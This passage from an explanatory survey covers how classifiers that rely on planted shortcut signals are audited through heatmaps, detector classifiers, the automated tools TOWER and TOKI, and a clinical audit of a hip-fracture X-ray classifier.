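They then compared heatmaps from good and bad networks. Let $E_{\text{good}}(x)$ and $E_{\text{bad}}(x)$ be the two networks' heatmaps for an image, and let $S$ be a measure of how similar two pictures look. On this measure, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The two measures that matter most for an audit are

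$$\text{cause for concern} = S\big(E_{\text{bad}}(x),\, E_{\text{good}}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{false alarm} = S\big(E_{\text{good}}(x^{+}),\, E_{\text{bad}}(x^{+})\big)$$

A high cause-for-concern score means that the bad network's heatmaps look like the good network's on ordinary images, so nothing in them would alert an inspector. A high false-alarm score means that the good network's heatmaps look like the bad network's on tagged images, so an inspector might reject a network that ignores the tag.

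The table gives both scores for four kinds of heatmap and shows how closely the bad networks' heatmaps matched an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal.

| Heatmap | Match for a tag | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Match for a blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
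| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none revealed the blur. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best but also had the highest cause-for-concern and false-alarm scores. Its heatmaps probably depend more on the image than on what the network has learned.

The scores of about 0.37 for the other three methods are harder to interpret. They mean that the two networks' heatmaps of ordinary X-rays looked rather different, but an inspector has only one of the two heatmaps, and two good networks with different random seeds might differ as much. The false-alarm scores are a clearer warning. They show that a good network's heatmap can highlight a tag that has almost no effect on its labels.

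The other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. For the X-rays, the TCAV concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected the reliance on a tag when someone added the tag to these concepts. With only the anatomical concepts, the scores for good and bad networks were too similar to tell apart statistically.

With influence functions, an inspector has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice that the most influential training images have tags too. A common quality check for this method measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the correct class. This check can mislead, because the share rose when the network relied on a shortcut.

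### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to *Post Hoc Explanations* in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They objected first to the similarity scores. To test these scores, they invented ideal heatmaps that reveal a shortcut as clearly as possible and useless ones made of random noise. The ideal heatmaps got a cause-for-concern score of 0.991 and the noise got 0.996, so the score can't distinguish a perfect explanation from a worthless one, at least in this simple example.

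Their alternative replaces the human inspector with a second classifier, the detector. The detector receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a network that relies on a shortcut. The detector's accuracy is called the explainer divergence score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the shortcut.

Cardozo and colleagues used images of computer-generated shapes and three planted signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table gives the range of the detector's accuracy across the three signals.

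| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The detector did better than guessing even on images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it. With heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time on such images, although a person would see nothing unusual in them. Relying on a shortcut seems to change how a network processes images without the shortcut too, and the change shows up in some explanations.

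This result doesn't help human inspectors, who can't see the difference, and it offers little to most auditors. The detector was trained on 140 networks, half of which had the exact shortcut it was meant to find, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the detector was given no description of it. An auditor usually has one classifier and no collection of good and bad copies. Anyone who could build such a collection would already know the shortcut and could test for it directly.

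It also isn't clear whether the detector would work on real photographs, where shortcuts are less uniform than a stripe in a fixed position. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that researchers look for ways to extract this hidden information, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't yet give auditors a tool they can use.

### Automating the inspector

A program can inspect thousands of explanations where a person can manage 120, but it is hard to give the program a standard for what counts as suspicious. The program that Groce and colleagues built took its standard from the participants, copying each verdict they gave on a message to very similar messages with the same label. The copied approvals were right 92% of the time, but the copied rejections only 19%. Because correct labels were common, a copied approval was likely to be right, whereas a mistake on one message was weak evidence of mistakes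 on similar ones.

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER, a tool that automatically judges whether an explanation is trustworthy. TOWER checks whether the words in a LIME explanation are related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. It measures this with word embeddings, which are similar for words used in similar contexts. For the newsgroups, "post" has a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "atheism", so an explanation made up of such words would count as untrustworthy.

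To choose TOWER's settings, the researchers trained about 1,600 classifiers, many on deliberately damaged data. One way they damaged the data was to add the same irrelevant sentence to every text in a class, which creates a shortcut. TOWER's ratings fell as the share of texts with such a sentence rose.

The researchers then compared TOWER with human judgement on explanations from eight existing classifiers. Three of the researchers labelled the explanations. Before seeing an explanation, each labeller guessed the text's category, and the researchers dropped the text if a guess was wrong. This removed 139 of 501 texts, so even attentive readers often disagreed with the official labels. After other exclusions, 328 explanations remained, of which the labellers accepted 293, rejected 21 and were undecided about 14.

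TOWER did badly. It flagged about 70 explanations as untrustworthy, but only ten were among the 21 that people had rejected, so its precision was 14% and its recall 48%. It agreed with the human labels on 40% of the explanations, whereas a rule that accepted everything would have agreed on 89%. Because people rejected only 21 explanations, the recall is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 68%.

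Some of the failures have obvious causes. About half of the clear disagreements came from collections of reviews, where the classes are called "positive" and "negative". A word like "sloppy" is good evidence that a review is negative, but it isn't especially close to the word "negative". TOWER also evaluates each word separately, so it can't use the context in a phrase such as "not good".

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents TOKI, a later tool that several of the same researchers worked on. TOKI first identifies keywords that a classifier should rely on, then looks for other words related to them. For example, "extension" is closely related to "file", which is related to "computer", though "extension" and "computer" may seem unrelated.

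TOKI was 142% more accurate than a rule that trusts a prediction if the classifier is confident, when both were tested against human judgements of about 8,000 predictions. If accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts, the rule was right at most 41% of the time, since 2.42 times its accuracy can't exceed 100%. The comparison is therefore better evidence that confidence is a poor guide to whether a prediction rests on sensible words than that TOKI could replace a person.

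Tung and colleagues also give an example in which an inspector's suspicion correctly predicted a failure. A classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative with high confidence, mainly because of words such as "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers removed some of these words, the classifier labelled the review positive, although it still contained "too slow" and "give up". When they added "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review without changing its meaning, the label changed to negative.

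A standard robustness test had missed the problem. The first review's label did not change under an automated attack or when the researchers replaced the influential words with synonyms. More generally, attacks that used TOKI's verdicts fooled classifiers more effectively, and with fewer changes, than an established attack did. A suspicious explanation therefore gives a team something specific to test, even if the program is often wrong about which explanations are suspicious.

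Both tools evaluate words by meaning, so, like the crowd workers who cleaned the newsgroup classifier, they would miss a shortcut word that looks relevant. A large language model could probably handle "not good" and "sloppy" better than word embeddings, but researchers would also have to test it against human labels, using many more than 21 bad explanations.

Images are harder, because a program first has to divide them into parts it can name or compare. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as possible concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

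### The hip-fracture audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing medical systems that doesn't depend on someone happening to notice a fault. The auditor first defines the clinical task, considers which errors could occur and what harm each would do, and maps the parts of the system that could cause them. After collecting the necessary data and documents, the auditor tests the system. The tests include reading its errors for patterns, measuring its performance on subgroups and altering inputs to provoke failures. The team then decides how to reduce the risks found and continues to monitor the system in use.

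Hip fractures are a good subject for such an audit because a classifier can detect them well for the wrong reasons. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a neural network relied on the type of scanner to detect them.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a different hip-fracture classifier in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures in patients in the emergency department*. The classifier, trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, was ready for use by the usual standards. On 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without from the same hospital, it had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, its AUC was 0.980.

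The evaluation found two problems that these figures had not shown. First, the threshold chosen in Adelaide gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms at Stanford. AUC can't reveal this, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the X-rays. Suppose three fractures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and every healthy hip scores below 0.5. If all the scores are 0.25 lower at another hospital, the ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses two of the three fractures. A person reading individual X-rays would also have trouble seeing this problem, because detecting it takes labelled cases from the second hospital.

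The other problem was a higher error rate on patients whose bones were already abnormal, for example because of Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal. Expert inspection is good at finding this kind of fault because a radiologist can recognise diseased bone at a glance.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported both problems as barriers to safe deployment, even though the classifier had outperformed the radiologists. A hospital that still wanted to use it could set the threshold using its own X-rays and, for patients with abnormal bones, have a radiologist read the X-rays without relying on the classifier.
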